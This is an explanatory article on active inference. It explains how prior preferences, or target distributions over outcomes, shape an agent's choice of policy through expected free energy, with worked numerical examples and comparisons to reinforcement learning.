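# Prior preferences in active inference: how target distributions over outcomes guide action through expected free energy

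## What is an active inference agent, and what are its prior preferences?

Active inference is a theory of how an organism or artificial agent perceives its surroundings and acts on them. It grew out of theoretical neuroscience, chiefly through the work of Karl Friston at University College London. The agent has a probabilistic model of how its surroundings produce what it observes, and it uses the model both to infer what is happening now and to predict the results of each possible course of action. Its goals are expressed as a probability distribution over outcomes, usually called its *prior preferences*, whereas most theories of decision give the agent a reward or utility to maximise. The agent favours plans whose predicted outcomes come close to its prior preferences.

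Active inference began in neuroscience, but researchers now also use it in other fields. *Introducing ActiveInference.jl* (Nehrer, Laursen and colleagues, 2025), which describes a software library for building active inference agents, mentions uses in computational psychiatry, population modelling and robotics. Within neuroscience, *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* (2026) presents simulations of neural activity based on the theory.

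Most of the definitions use an invented example, in which an agent looks after a machine that either works or has jammed. The agent cannot see inside the machine, only a status lamp that is green or red. At each step, it can wait or press a reset button.

### The world and the agent's model of it

The *generative process* is the real-world process that produces the agent's observations, whether or not the agent knows how it works. The *generative model* is the agent's probabilistic model of how states change and produce observations. Both usually take the form of a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard way to describe a decision problem in which the agent cannot observe the state of the world directly. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action.

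Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, define the process with finite sets of states, observations and actions, a final time step, and two functions. The transition function gives the probability of each next state for each current state and action. The emission function gives the probability of each observation in each state. Textbook versions also include a reward, which Torresan and colleagues leave out because the agent's preferences replace it.

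The generative model has the same parts, but filled with the agent's own estimates. By convention each part has a letter. The likelihood matrix, A, holds the probability of each observation in each hidden state, with one column per state, and every column sums to one. For the lamp it might look like this:

| | Machine working | Machine jammed |
|---|---|---|
| Green lamp | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Red lamp | 0.1 | 0.8 |

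The transition probabilities, B, form one matrix per action. Suppose that a reset leaves the machine working with probability 0.9, whatever its previous state. If the agent waits instead, a working machine keeps working with probability 0.9 and a jammed one stays jammed. A last vector, D, holds the agent's belief about the initial state, say 0.7 for working and 0.3 for jammed. "Belief" here means only a probability distribution that the agent uses in its calculations.

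A *policy* in active inference is a sequence of future actions that the agent evaluates as one plan, so two possible actions over three steps make eight policies. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward, a policy is instead a rule that assigns an action to each state. Champion, Grześ and Bowman (2021), in *Realising Active Inference in Variational Message Passing*, point out that this difference lets an active inference agent act differently when it returns to the same state, for instance by first gathering information and then exploiting it.

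For a given policy π, the parts multiply into one joint distribution over everything that might happen up to the final step T:

P(o₁…o_T, s₁…s_T | π) = P(s₁) × ∏ P(s_t | s_{t−1}, π) × ∏ P(o_t | s_t)

Here s stands for states and o for observations. D gives the first factor, B gives the transition factors from the second step on, and A gives the observation factors. If the agent does not know A and B, it can also hold probability distributions over their entries and revise them with experience.

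The model and the process need not agree. If someone rewires the lamp so that it always shows green, the process changes, but the agent's matrix and the inferences drawn from it stay the same. Even a well-fitted model simplifies. Van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024), in *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time*, note that the model usually has far fewer states than the environment it represents. Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues (2016), in *Active inference and learning*, assign actions to the process, because they happen in the world, and policies to the model, because the agent has to infer which one it is pursuing.

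The most common test case in the literature is a T-shaped maze. A simulated rat starts in the centre, one of the two upper arms contains food, and a cue in the lower arm shows which. Once the rat enters an upper arm, it cannot leave. *Computational Phenotyping in Psychiatry* (Schwartenbeck and Friston, 2016) models this maze with eight hidden states, one for each combination of four locations and two food positions. The rat can make seven different observations, so its likelihood matrix has seven rows and eight columns.

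### Nats, entropy and KL divergence

Surprise is one of three measures from information theory that recur throughout the subject. An outcome with probability p has a surprise of −ln p, measured in *nats* because the logarithm is natural. An outcome with probability 0.37 has a surprise of about 1 nat, and a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of about 0.69 nats.

*Entropy* is the average surprise of a distribution, so it measures how uncertain the outcome is. It is 0.69 nats for a lamp that shows green half the time, 0.50 nats for one that shows green 80% of the time, and zero for one that always shows green.

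The *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence, or relative entropy) measures in nats how far one distribution Q lies from another, P:

KL[Q ‖ P] = Σ Q(o) ln [Q(o) / P(o)]

The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. From a forecast of 0.5 green and 0.5 red to a reference of 0.8 green and 0.2 red, it is 0.22 nats. In the opposite direction it is 0.19 nats, so the order of the distributions matters, as it will for preferences.

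### Forming beliefs about the present

If the red lamp comes on, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each state by the probability of red in that state, which gives 0.07 for working and 0.24 for jammed. These sum to 0.31, the probability the model assigned to seeing red, and dividing 0.24 by 0.31 gives a 0.77 probability of a jam. In a large model, that sum covers too many combinations of states to compute. The agent therefore starts from an approximate belief Q(s) and adjusts it to minimise the *variational free energy*, F = Σ Q(s) ln [Q(s) / P(o, s)], which it can compute without that sum. Rearranged, F equals KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s | o)] − ln P(o). The second term, the surprise of the observation, does not depend on Q, and the first cannot fall below zero, so lowering F moves Q towards the exact answer from Bayes' rule. If the agent kept its prior of 0.7 for working after seeing red,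 its free energy would be 1.68 nats; the exact answer lowers it to 1.17, which equals the surprise. The agent uses variational free energy for observations it already has, and evaluates plans with the expected free energy, which includes its preferences.

### The target distribution

The *target distribution* is the probability distribution that encodes what the agent should bring about. In a discrete problem it is a list of probabilities, one per outcome, that add up to one. For the lamp, take this list:

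- green light: 0.8
- red light: 0.2

An agent's prior preferences might be that it should bring about a green light with probability 0.8 and a red light with probability 0.2. While citing exceptions, Torresan and colleagues observe that designers must specify these preferences in advance, since active inference agents in general cannot learn what they ought to do. Champion and colleagues give the extreme example of an agent called Bob, who can feel hungry or fed. Setting the target probability to zero for hungry and one for fed makes his preference as strong as it can be.

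Only the ratios between the target probabilities express preference. Green is four times as probable as red, a difference of 1.39 nats in log probability. Many papers write the target directly in logarithms. Schwartenbeck and Friston give their rat +4 for an observation with food, −4 for an arm without food and 0 for anything else. They interpret +4 as a belief that food is about 55 (e⁴) times more likely than a neutral outcome, which makes it a strong preference. Converted to probabilities over the seven observations, the scores give each of the two food outcomes 0.49, each neutral one 0.009 and each empty arm 0.0002. As Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) note in *Active inference*, adding a constant to every score changes nothing.

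The target is distinct from the agent's forecasts, despite Schwartenbeck and Friston's wording. After the red lamp, with the jam at 0.77, the agent's model predicts green at the next step with probability 0.34 if it waits and 0.83 if it resets. These forecasts depend on the policy and on what the agent has seen, while the target probability of green stays at 0.8. The KL divergence from forecast to target is 0.49 nats for waiting and 0.003 for resetting, and a difference like this gives the agent a reason to press the button. Similarly, in van Oostrum and colleagues' maze example, the agent prefers food, but before it has seen an informative cue, it assigns a probability of one half to finding food in the left arm.

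The target probability of 0.8 for green is not a utility, at least without further argument, and it does not mean that green is four times as good as red. *The anatomy of choice* (Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues, 2013) does define utility as the logarithm of the target probability, which is harmless in itself. But doubling all of an agent's ordinary utilities leaves its choices between gambles unchanged, whereas doubling the logarithms of 0.8 and 0.2 and renormalising changes the target to 0.94 and 0.06, which is a different goal. The paper also gives a policy credit for the entropy of the states in which it might end, in addition to its expected utility. Whether an agent with the lamp target should aim for green every time or tolerate some red therefore depends on the rest of the objective, not only on the target probabilities.

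### Where the idea came from

The proposal to do without reward dates from around 2009. In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) observed that an organism stays alive only within a narrow range of states; a fish out of water, for example, has left its range. They reasoned that one could therefore specify good behaviour by the distribution of states the organism should occupy.

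They tried this on the mountain-car problem, a standard benchmark in which a car too weak to drive straight up a hill must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. Instead of a reward at the summit, they specified a bell-shaped probability density centred on it. They then altered the forces in a training environment so that these alone carried the car to the summit, and exposed the agent to 16 trials there with its actions switched off. The agent learned to expect that cars end up on the summit. Back in the ordinary landscape, it acted to fulfil that expectation by backing up the opposite slope and then climbing the hill.

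In that experiment, the preference was an expectation learned as part of the agent's model of how the world changes. The discrete formulation developed over the following years represented preferences separately. *What is value* (2012) set out how prior beliefs could replace cost functions in discrete decision processes. In *The anatomy of choice*, Friston and colleagues represented the agent's goals as a separate vector, c, a distribution over the state in which it should finish. By 2016, the preferences covered observations at each time step.

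The notation took longer to settle. Friston and colleagues wrote preferences as U and habits as C in *Active inference and learning*, while Schwartenbeck and Friston, in the same year, called the preferences a C-vector. Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues (2017) kept U in *Active Inference*. C eventually became the usual symbol for preferences. *Limb apraxia and active inference in the visuomotor pathways* (2026) uses the now usual set of A, B, C, D and E, with E for habits.

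The same object goes by many names:

| Name | Distribution over | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Desired equilibrium density | Position and velocity | Friston and colleagues, 2009 |
| Goals, or prior over final states (c) | The final hidden state | Friston and colleagues, 2013 |
| Prior preferences, or utility when in logarithms (U) | Observations | Friston and colleagues, 2016 and 2017 |
| C-vector | Observations | Schwartenbeck and Friston; Champion and colleagues |
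| Target distribution | Observations | Sajid and colleagues |
| Preference distribution (p_C) | Observations | van Oostrum and colleagues |
| Preference prior, goal prior (C) | Observations; sometimes states | Nehrer and colleagues |
| Preference distribution (P*) | States, in their experiments | Torresan and colleagues |

*The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) adds the term "preferred distribution". Some papers stay closer to the 2009 wording. *Variability in Action Selection Relates to Striatal Dopamine 2/3 Receptor Availability* (2020), a brain-imaging study, refers to "beliefs" about goal states, and *Learning action-oriented models through active inference* (2020) describes the agent's whole model as biased towards favourable observations.

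Authors also disagree about whether the target is part of the generative model. *Limb apraxia and active inference* counts C among the model's matrices, while van Oostrum and colleagues call the preference distribution "distinct from the generative model". No factor in the joint distribution given earlier contains the target, nor does any factor in the full versions that Champion and colleagues and Torresan and colleagues write out. The target enters only through the prior probability of each policy, which the agent computes from expected free energy. The agent behaves the same way whether or not that prior is counted as part of the model.

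## How does the target distribution turn into a choice of action?

An active inference agent scores each policy by its *expected free energy*, G, measured in nats, and favours the policies with the lowest scores. To compute a score, it forecasts what it will observe under the policy and compares that forecast with the target distribution. It then converts the scores into probabilities, selects and takes one action, and repeats the calculation when the next observation arrives.

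### Forecasting what each policy would bring

The agent starts from its current belief about the hidden state. For a given policy, it multiplies this belief by the transition matrix B for the first action to get a distribution over states one step ahead. It multiplies that distribution by the matrix for the second action, and so on to the end of the policy. It then multiplies each predicted state distribution by the likelihood matrix A to get the predicted observations.

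After the red light, the lamp agent's forecast of green at the next step was 0.83 if it resets and 0.34 if it waits. Suppose it plans two steps ahead and so compares four policies. If it resets and then waits, the probability that the machine is working is 0.9 after the reset and 0.81 after the wait, and the forecast of green for the second step is 0.77. If it waits twice, the forecast of green for the second step is 0.33.

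Champion, Bowman and colleagues call these predictions the *forecast distribution* in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*. They treat it as a separate distribution because it combines a belief about the present, which comes from inference, with A and B, which come from the generative model. They point out that derivations in this literature often apply Bayes' rule across two different distributions, although the rule relates the parts of a single one.

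### Risk plus ambiguity

For a single future step τ, the score is

G_τ(π) = KL[Q(o_τ | π) ‖ C(o_τ)] + Σ Q(s_τ | π) H[P(o_τ | s_τ)]

Q denotes the agent's forecasts, C is the target distribution, H is entropy, and the sum runs over the hidden states. The first term is the *risk*, the KL divergence from the predicted observations to the target. The second is the *ambiguity*, the average uncertainty about the observation that remains once the hidden state is known. Some papers set the target over hidden states, which changes the risk term, and researchers dispute whether adding risk and ambiguity in this way follows from a deeper principle. To explain how the agent chooses an action, the formula can be taken as the definition of expected free energy.

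The target appears only in the risk. Ambiguity depends on the columns of A. For the lamp, the column for a working machine has an entropy of 0.33 nats, and the column for a jammed one has an entropy of 0.50 nats. A jam therefore counts against a policy twice, because the lamp is usually red and its colour is harder to predict. For a reset, the risk at the next step is 0.003 and the ambiguity is 0.343, so G is 0.346. For waiting, the risk is 0.492 and the ambiguity is 0.465, so G is 0.957.

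In code, G_τ takes two dot products to compute. If s is the vector of predicted state probabilities and h lists the entropies of A's columns, then G_τ = (As)·(ln As − ln C) + h·s. *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) uses essentially this form for planning.

The score of a whole policy is the sum of the scores of its steps. For the four policies of the lamp agent, with totals taken from unrounded figures:

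| Policy | G, first step | G, second step | Total G | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset, reset | 0.346 | 0.346 | 0.691 | 0.36 |
| Reset, wait | 0.346 | 0.362 | 0.707 | 0.35 |
| Wait, reset | 0.957 | 0.346 | 1.303 | 0.19 |
| Wait, wait | 0.957 | 0.990 | 1.947 | 0.10 |

### From scores to probabilities

The last column comes from the *softmax* function, written σ, which turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to one:

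Q(π) = σ(−G(π)) = e^(−G(π)) / Σ e^(−G(π′))

The sum in the denominator runs over all the policies. The minus sign makes policies with lower scores more probable. Only differences between scores matter, because a constant added to every G cancels out. A policy that scores one nat lower than another is e, or about 2.7, times as probable. Pressing reset twice scores only 0.016 nats lower than pressing it once, so those two policies are almost equally probable.

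Many versions multiply G by a *precision* parameter γ before applying the softmax. High precision concentrates the probability on the policy with the lowest G, and very low precision makes the choice nearly random, as *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* explains. In the lamp example, raising γ from 1 to 4 raises the total probability of the two policies that begin with a reset from 0.71 to 0.95. As γ grows without limit, the agent takes the policy with the lowest G, unless there is a tie. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) uses this limit to recover a deterministic policy.

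An agent can infer its precision instead of using a constant set by the designer. Sajid and colleagues describe agents that have a prior over temperature, the inverse of precision, and infer the temperature along with everything else. Da Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, relate precision to the firing of dopamine neurons, which they interpret as encoding the agent's confidence in its choice of policy.

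### Picking an action, and planning again

Torresan and colleagues describe two ways for an agent to choose an action from a distribution over policies. It can find the most probable policy and take the action that policy prescribes for the present step. Or it can add up, for each action, the probabilities of all the policies that prescribe it now, and take the action with the largest total. The second rule is called *Bayesian model average*, and they use it in their experiments.

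The lamp agent presses reset under either rule, but the two rules can select different actions. Suppose one policy beginning with a wait has probability 0.4 and two policies beginning with a reset have 0.3 each. The first rule gives wait, the first action of the most probable policy, while the second gives reset, which has a total probability of 0.6. The second rule suits an agent with many near-duplicate policies, because policies that differ only in their later steps all count toward the action they share. Van Oostrum and colleagues use a third rule, in which the agent draws a policy at random according to the probabilities, so an action with a total probability of 0.3 is taken 30% of the time.

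Whichever rule it uses, the agent carries out only the action for the current step and discards the rest of the plan. It then receives an observation, updates its belief about the hidden state, and scores the policies again. Sajid and colleagues compare this to model predictive control, an engineering method in which a controller repeats its search over action sequences at every time step.

The T-maze example of van Oostrum and colleagues shows why this replanning matters. Their agent chooses one of four moves at each of two steps, which gives 16 policies. At the start, it does not know which arm holds the food. The most probable policy, at 0.091, is to go to the cue and stay there, while going to the cue and then to either arm has a probability of 0.083. Staying at the cue ranks highest because a step-by-step sum compares each future observation with a forecast based on what the agent knows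 at the start. The sum therefore counts 0.69 nats of information from the cue at both steps, even though a second look would teach the agent nothing. This does little harm because the agent replans after reading the cue. By then it has no uncertainty about the food, so the information term drops to zero and moving to the arm with the food becomes the most probable choice.

When the agent in the maze evaluates "cue, then left arm", it gives itself even odds of finding food, although it would choose the correct arm after reading the cue. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) makes the general point that G scores fixed sequences of actions, so it does not represent how later actions would depend on later observations. Credit for information partly makes up for this, because it draws the agent to the cue even though the agent cannot yet represent how the cue would help it choose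 an arm. A variant called *sophisticated inference* scores the dependence directly, by working backwards through a tree of possible observations and the actions that would follow them.

The computation needed for both versions grows quickly with the number of steps. Four possible actions at each of ten steps make 1,048,576 policies. Da Costa and colleagues suggest that the agent stop evaluating a policy as soon as its G rises far above the best one so far, which they compare to the way people abandon a line of thought when they encounter a large loss. They concede that this pruning is inadequate for long horizons.

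### Where past observations enter

So far the probability of a policy has depended only on its future. Many papers add a second term:

Q(π) = σ(−G(π) − F(π))

F(π) is the variational free energy of the observations so far, assuming the agent has been following policy π. *Unveiling the Aha! moment*, which models sudden insight, gives the distribution over policies as σ(−G) before the agent takes perceptual evidence into account and σ(−G − F) afterwards.

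This is Bayes' rule written in logarithms. F(π) approximates the surprise of the past observations under π, so e^(−F(π)) approximates their probability, and multiplying it by the prior weight e^(−G(π)) gives the posterior weight. If two policies have the same G but one has an F one nat lower because it explains the past better, that policy is about 2.7 times as probable. The prior over policies is unusual because G depends on the agent's current beliefs, so it shifts with every new observation. Sajid and colleagues say this is rare in Bayesian accounts, and Van Oostrum and colleagues note that one could object to calling it a "prior" at all.

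F affects the choice of policy only if the agent doesn't know which actions it has taken. If the agent remembers its actions, all the remaining policies share the same past, so F is the same for each of them and cancels in the softmax, leaving σ(−G). *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) compares such agents with agents that have no record of their actions and must infer from their observations which policy they have been following. For the second kind, each policy covers the whole episode, past and future, and F lowers the probability of policies that fit the observations badly.

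In the paper, ten agents of each kind trained for 100 episodes in a small T-maze with up to 64 policies. The agents that knew their actions reached the goal consistently from episode 33, apart from a few lapses. The others did so from episode 36 and made slightly more mistakes overall. They also needed a good deal more computation because, without a record of their actions, they had to maintain a separate account of the past for every policy.

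Van Oostrum and colleagues think F matters in fewer cases. They compute G from the actions the agent actually performed, so evidence about past actions can affect the next one only if the agent has habits that link the two. For example, an agent that nearly always goes left twice or right twice learns something about its next move by inferring its last. Adding a term for these habits, E(π), gives the full formula σ(ln E(π) − G(π) − F(π)). Both Da Costa and colleagues and van Oostrum and colleagues instead print ln E with a minus sign in their final expression, which would make an agent avoid its habits.

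### Information gain and pragmatic value

G has a second standard form, which describes the same number differently:

G_τ(π) = −(information gain) − (pragmatic value)

*Information gain* is the average KL divergence from the agent's belief about the hidden state before an observation to its belief afterwards, Σ Q(o | π) KL[Q(s | o, π) ‖ Q(s | π)]. *Pragmatic value* is the expected log probability of the predicted observations under the target, Σ Q(o | π) ln C(o), which is at most zero because the logarithm of a probability is never positive. Both terms have a minus sign in G, so a policy scores better when its predicted observations are more informative or more probable under the target. Information gain is also called epistemic value or salience, and pragmatic value is also called extrinsic value or utility.

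The proof that the two forms are equal takes four lines. Risk is the average of ln Q(o | π) − ln C(o) over the forecast, and ambiguity is the average of −ln P(o | s). Writing E for the average over the forecast of states and observations together, and leaving out the time index:

1. G(π) = E[ln Q(o | π) − ln P(o | s) − ln C(o)]
2. By Bayes' rule, P(o | s) / Q(o | π) = Q(s | o, π) / Q(s | π)
3. Hence ln Q(o | π) − ln P(o | s) = −[ln Q(s | o, π) − ln Q(s | π)]
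4. Hence G(π) = −E[ln Q(s | o, π) − ln Q(s | π)] − E[ln C(o)]

The first average in the last line is the information gain and the second is the pragmatic value. Champion and colleagues give the full proof in the opposite direction. Line 2 uses the assumption that observations depend on the policy only through the state, and needs the exact posterior Q(s | o, π). An agent that uses an approximate posterior instead will on average underestimate the information gain, and its two versions of G will differ.

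The same algebra shows how risk and ambiguity together contain the information term. Risk includes the entropy of the predicted observations with a minus sign, so more varied outcomes lower a policy's risk, other things being equal. Ambiguity adds back the part of that entropy due to noise, which would remain even if the agent knew the state. The entropy of the predicted observations minus this noise is the information gain.

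### A worked example

The next example keeps the target of green with probability 0.8 and red with probability 0.2, but replaces the machine with three one-step policies.

- Policy 1 leads for certain to a state in which the lamp shows green 80% of the time.
- Policy 2 leads with equal chance to a state in which the lamp is always green or a state in which it is always red.
- Policy 3 leads for certain to the state in which the lamp is always green.

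Under policy 1 the forecast is 0.8 green and 0.2 red, identical to the target, so the risk is zero. The state leaves the colour uncertain, with an entropy of 0.500, so G = 0 + 0.500 = 0.500. In the second form, the information gain is zero because the agent already knows which state it will be in, so seeing the lamp cannot change its belief. The pragmatic value is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.500, so G is again 0.500.

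Under Policy 2, green and red are equally likely, so the risk is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.223. Each state determines the lamp's colour, so the ambiguity is zero and G = 0.223. The second form gives the same G. Seeing the lamp takes the agent from even odds about the state to certainty, an information gain of ln 2 = 0.693. The pragmatic value is 0.5 ln 0.8 + 0.5 ln 0.2 = −0.916, so G = −0.693 + 0.916 = 0.223.

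With policy 3, green is certain, so the risk is ln(1/0.8) = 0.223 and the ambiguity is zero. There is nothing to learn, and the pragmatic value is ln 0.8 = −0.223. Both forms give G = 0.223.

| | Policy 1: 80% green | Policy 2: coin flip | Policy 3: certain green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Ambiguity | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| Information gain | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Pragmatic value | −0.500 | −0.916 | −0.223 |
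| G, by either form | 0.500 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Probability, with γ = 1 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The agent is indifferent between a certain green light and a coin flip between green and red, although its target makes green four times as probable as red. The second form shows why. The flip replaces green with red half the time, and each replacement lowers pragmatic value by ln 0.8 − ln 0.2 = 1.386 nats, for an average loss of 0.693. Finding out which of two equally likely states it is in gives the agent 0.693 nats of information gain, which exactly offsets that loss.

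Certain green and the flip tie only when the target probability of green is 0.8. For a target that gives green probability c, certain green scores −ln c and the flip scores −½ ln[c(1 − c)] − ln 2. With a target of 0.9, certain green scores 0.105 and the flip 0.511, so the agent favours certain green. With a target of 0.7, certain green scores 0.357 and the flip 0.087, so the agent favours the flip. Lowering the target from 0.9 to 0.7 therefore makes the agent prefer a gamble to a guaranteed green light, which might surprise a designer who only meant to make it care a little less about green.

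The information that decides the choice need not be useful. The example ends after one step, so the agent can do nothing with its knowledge of how the flip came out, but the information gain still counts in full toward G. How much counts also depends on how the designer divides the world into states and noise. A fourth policy might lead for certain to a single state in which the lamp is green half the time at random. The agent would see green or red with even odds, as under the flip, so the risk would still be 0.223. But the randomness would now count as 0.693 nats of ambiguity, and G would be 0.916 instead of 0.223. Two models that make identical predictions about the lamp can therefore lead to different choices.

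Policy 1 would come first on risk alone because its forecast matches the target perfectly, but the ambiguity term puts it last. Whether the agent pursues the best outcome or reproduces the target's proportions therefore depends on ambiguity as well as on the target. At γ = 1, policy 1's disadvantage is small, and the agent still gives it a probability of 0.27. At γ = 10, that probability falls to 0.03, and the other two policies are equally likely.

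### Novelty: learning the model itself

The example assumes that the agent knows A, and hence that the lamp in policy 1 shows green 80% of the time. An agent that is still learning its model can also gain information about the model's parameters, and many versions of G reward this with *novelty* terms:

G_τ(π) = risk + ambiguity − E[KL[Q(A | o_τ, s_τ) ‖ Q(A)]] − E[KL[Q(B | s_τ+1, s_τ) ‖ Q(B)]]

The first novelty term measures how much the agent expects its beliefs about A to change after seeing observation o in state s. The second does the same for B after a move from one state to the next. Since both terms lower G, the agent favours policies that take it to parts of the world its model describes poorly. Information gain about states concerns uncertainty about where the agent is, while novelty concerns uncertainty about how the world works. Torresan and colleagues condition the B term on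 an observation and a state from the same step. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* uses two successive states, which suits the term better because B describes what happens between steps.

To compute novelty, the agent needs a measure of how well it knows each parameter, which it gets from a running count of each observation under each hidden state. It estimates a column of A by dividing that state's counts by their total. The counts are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of probabilities. Since the agent cannot see the state, it divides each new count among the states according to its belief. If it saw a red light and ended the episode believing with probability 0.77 that the machine had been jammed at that moment, it would add 0.77 to the count of red under "jammed" and 0.23 to the count of red under "working".

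Novelty shrinks as the counts grow. Da Costa and colleagues derive an approximation that reduces to one divided by twice the total count for a known state with two possible observations. Suppose the 80% in policy 1 comes from four green lights and one red. The novelty of visiting that state is then about 0.10 nats (the exact figure is 0.084), and G falls from 0.50 to about 0.40. After forty green lights and ten red, the estimate is still 80%, but the novelty of another visit is only 0.01 nats.

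Because of this decline, the agent shifts from exploration to exploitation without a schedule set by the designer. Early on, novelty can outweigh a moderate difference in risk and lead the agent to visit a state it has no reason to prefer. As the counts accumulate, risk and ambiguity come to determine the ranking. In the T-maze experiment with the two kinds of agent, the agents knew from the start how observations related to states and had to learn only the transitions, so the reward for exploration came from the B term.

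## Why are preferences kept apart from the world and from the agent's predictions?

The lamp agent's predictions change as it learns, but its target does not. The target is also not part of the generative process, since nothing about the machine or its lamp makes green better than red. Active inference keeps the target apart from the world largely by convention. Keeping it apart from the agent's predictions matters more, because otherwise an agent can come to prefer whatever outcomes it is used to, or badly overestimate its chances of success.

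### Reward in the environment, preference in the agent

Reinforcement learning usually treats reward as part of the environment. The agent receives a number with each new observation and learns to maximize the total. Sajid and colleagues think value should belong to the agent instead. In active inference, a reward is one sensory outcome among many, and the agent may prefer it or be indifferent to it. How rewarding an outcome is, in their words, is "a feature of the creature", so it can differ between two agents in the same environment or within one agent over time.

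Suppose a second agent, a tester, has to check that the lamp machine's red light comes on. It has the same A and B as the first agent, but its target is 0.2 green and 0.8 red. After the red light, both agents make the same forecasts. The first agent still favours resetting, but the tester favours waiting, because its G is 0.52 for waiting and 1.26 for resetting. The machine and the agents' beliefs about it are the same, so the difference in what they favour comes only from their targets.

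Sajid and colleagues also argue that reward explains little if it means whatever reinforces behaviour. A person goes to the café because coffee is rewarding, and the evidence that coffee is rewarding is that the person goes to the café. Reward functions are also hard to write. Sajid and colleagues ask whether an agent that controls a thermostat should earn reward for turning on the heating only in winter. An agent that simply prefers a comfortable temperature can work out for itself when heating helps. But a designer could reward the temperature instead of the heating, so the example is an objection to a badly chosen reward rather than to reward in general.

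In simulations, Sajid and colleagues compared an active inference agent with two reinforcement learners on FrozenLake, a grid world in which an agent must cross a frozen lake without falling through a hole. One reinforcement learner used Q-learning, which estimates the long-term reward of each action directly from experience. The other was Bayesian and learned a model of the environment. When the reward signal was removed, the active inference agent still explored to improve its model and the Q-learning agent did not, but the Bayesian reinforcement learner behaved much like the active inference agent. Exploration without reward therefore seems to depend much more on whether the agent represents its own uncertainty than on where the theory puts value.

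Torresan and colleagues doubt that the two frameworks differ as much as their advocates often claim. They argue that choosing a preference distribution amounts to designing a reward function. A hard target resembles a sparse reward, which the agent gets only at the goal, and a soft target resembles a dense one, which also gives some credit along the way. In any standard decision problem with reward, the designer can redefine an observation as the ordinary observation paired with its reward, then write a target that favours pairs with high reward. Many large implementations of active inference do this because they are tested on benchmarks that already come with a reward.

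For example, *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026) tests a planner on standard control problems, such as swinging a pendulum upright. The reward is a known function r of the observation y, and the planner's target distribution is proportional to exp(r(y)). The reinforcement learning methods in the comparison use the same r as their reward.

Sajid and colleagues partly concede the point. They write that "in one sense" the distinction is false, because one can read a reward function as a log preference and vice versa. They maintain that matching a distribution is still a different aim from maximising reward. That difference concerns how the agent uses the target rather than where the target is located. They also write that active inference "bypasses" the problem of badly specified rewards. This goes too far, because somebody still has to specify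 the target or a way of learning it, and can get either wrong. Treating reward as an observation adds another difficulty, since the agent then prefers a high reading on the reward channel, whatever produces it.

The convention is still useful because it lets a designer change an agent's goal without changing its model of the world, and compare agents that share a model but have different preferences. Reinforcement learning with a learned model also allows this if the reward function is a separate component.

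### The target is not the marginal likelihood

Many papers write the target as P(o), without marking it as a preference. The same symbol commonly stands for the *marginal likelihood*, or evidence, which is the probability that the generative model assigns to an observation after averaging over hidden states. Given what the lamp agent knows about the machine, it expects its first observation to be green with a marginal likelihood of 0.69 and red with 0.31. The target, which describes what the agent should bring about, assigns 0.8 to green and 0.2 to red.

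Champion and colleagues show that the shared symbol has led to confusion. They quote a 2019 paper by Parr and Friston that compares an active inference agent to a "crooked scientist" who designs experiments to confirm prior beliefs, and equates the preference with the evidence for the model. If the two were equal, the lamp agent's goal would be to see green 69% of the time, because that is what it expects.

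They also examine a less obvious way to arrive at the same result. Suppose the target is a joint distribution over states and observations, with C(s) for its probabilities over states and C(o) for its probabilities over observations. It seems natural to give the target the same likelihood matrix as the model, since a lamp shows red in a jammed machine whatever anybody wants. That assumption causes no trouble here. But some older derivations also assume that the target and the model agree about what each observation reveals, that is, about the probability of each state given the observation. With both assumptions, Bayes' rule gives, for every state s:

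P(o | s) D(s) / P(o) = P(o | s) C(s) / C(o)

D is the agent's belief about the initial state. If every state can produce the observation, we can cancel P(o | s), which leaves D(s) = C(s) × P(o)/C(o). The last factor is the same for every state, and D and C each add up to one, so the factor must be one and D and C are identical. The lamp agent started with a belief of 0.7 for working and 0.3 for jammed, so it would have to aim for a machine that is jammed 30% of the time. Champion and colleagues find the problem only in earlier publications. They also discuss how the two distributions might coincide in a system that has already settled into the steady state that defines its target, but an agent is not always in such a state.

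Confusing preferences with beliefs can distort an agent's perception as well as its goals. Given the lamp's likelihood matrix, a target of 0.8 for green corresponds to a target of 0.86 for a working machine. Suppose the agent used 0.86 as its prior belief instead of 0.7. After a red light, it would put the probability of a jam at 0.57 instead of 0.77. Its forecast of green after waiting would rise from 0.34 to 0.47, and the risk of waiting would fall from 0.49 to 0.27 nats, so it would have less reason to press reset. A stronger preference would increase the error. If the target for a working machine were 0.99 and the agent used that as its prior, it would still be 93% sure after a red light that the machine was working.

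Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, give a more general reason for the separation. Bayesian inference computes a posterior distribution from a model and data, but it does not specify which outcomes are good, so goals have to come from outside. Millidge et al. therefore add a "separate and exogenous" distribution over the observations the agent wishes to obtain. They call it the desire distribution, and it plays the same role as the target.

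### The biased generative model

Some versions of active inference mix preferences and predictions on purpose. The mountain-car agent of 2009 learned to expect that cars end up on the summit, then acted to fulfil that expectation. Such an agent has a *biased generative model*, which gives preferred outcomes a higher probability than the environment alone would justify. For example, an agent that wants a glass of water predicts that it is drinking one. This prediction is wrong while the glass is still on the table, and the agent removes the error by picking up the glass and drinking.

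Building preferences into the agent's predictions is appealing because one quantity, prediction error, then drives both perception and action. But an agent can also remove the error by changing its prediction, which is often easier than acting to fulfil it. A biased model therefore works only if experience does not erase the bias. The agent must also be able to bring about the predicted outcome. The car was able to reach the summit, but if getting there had depended on luck, expecting to arrive would not have helped.

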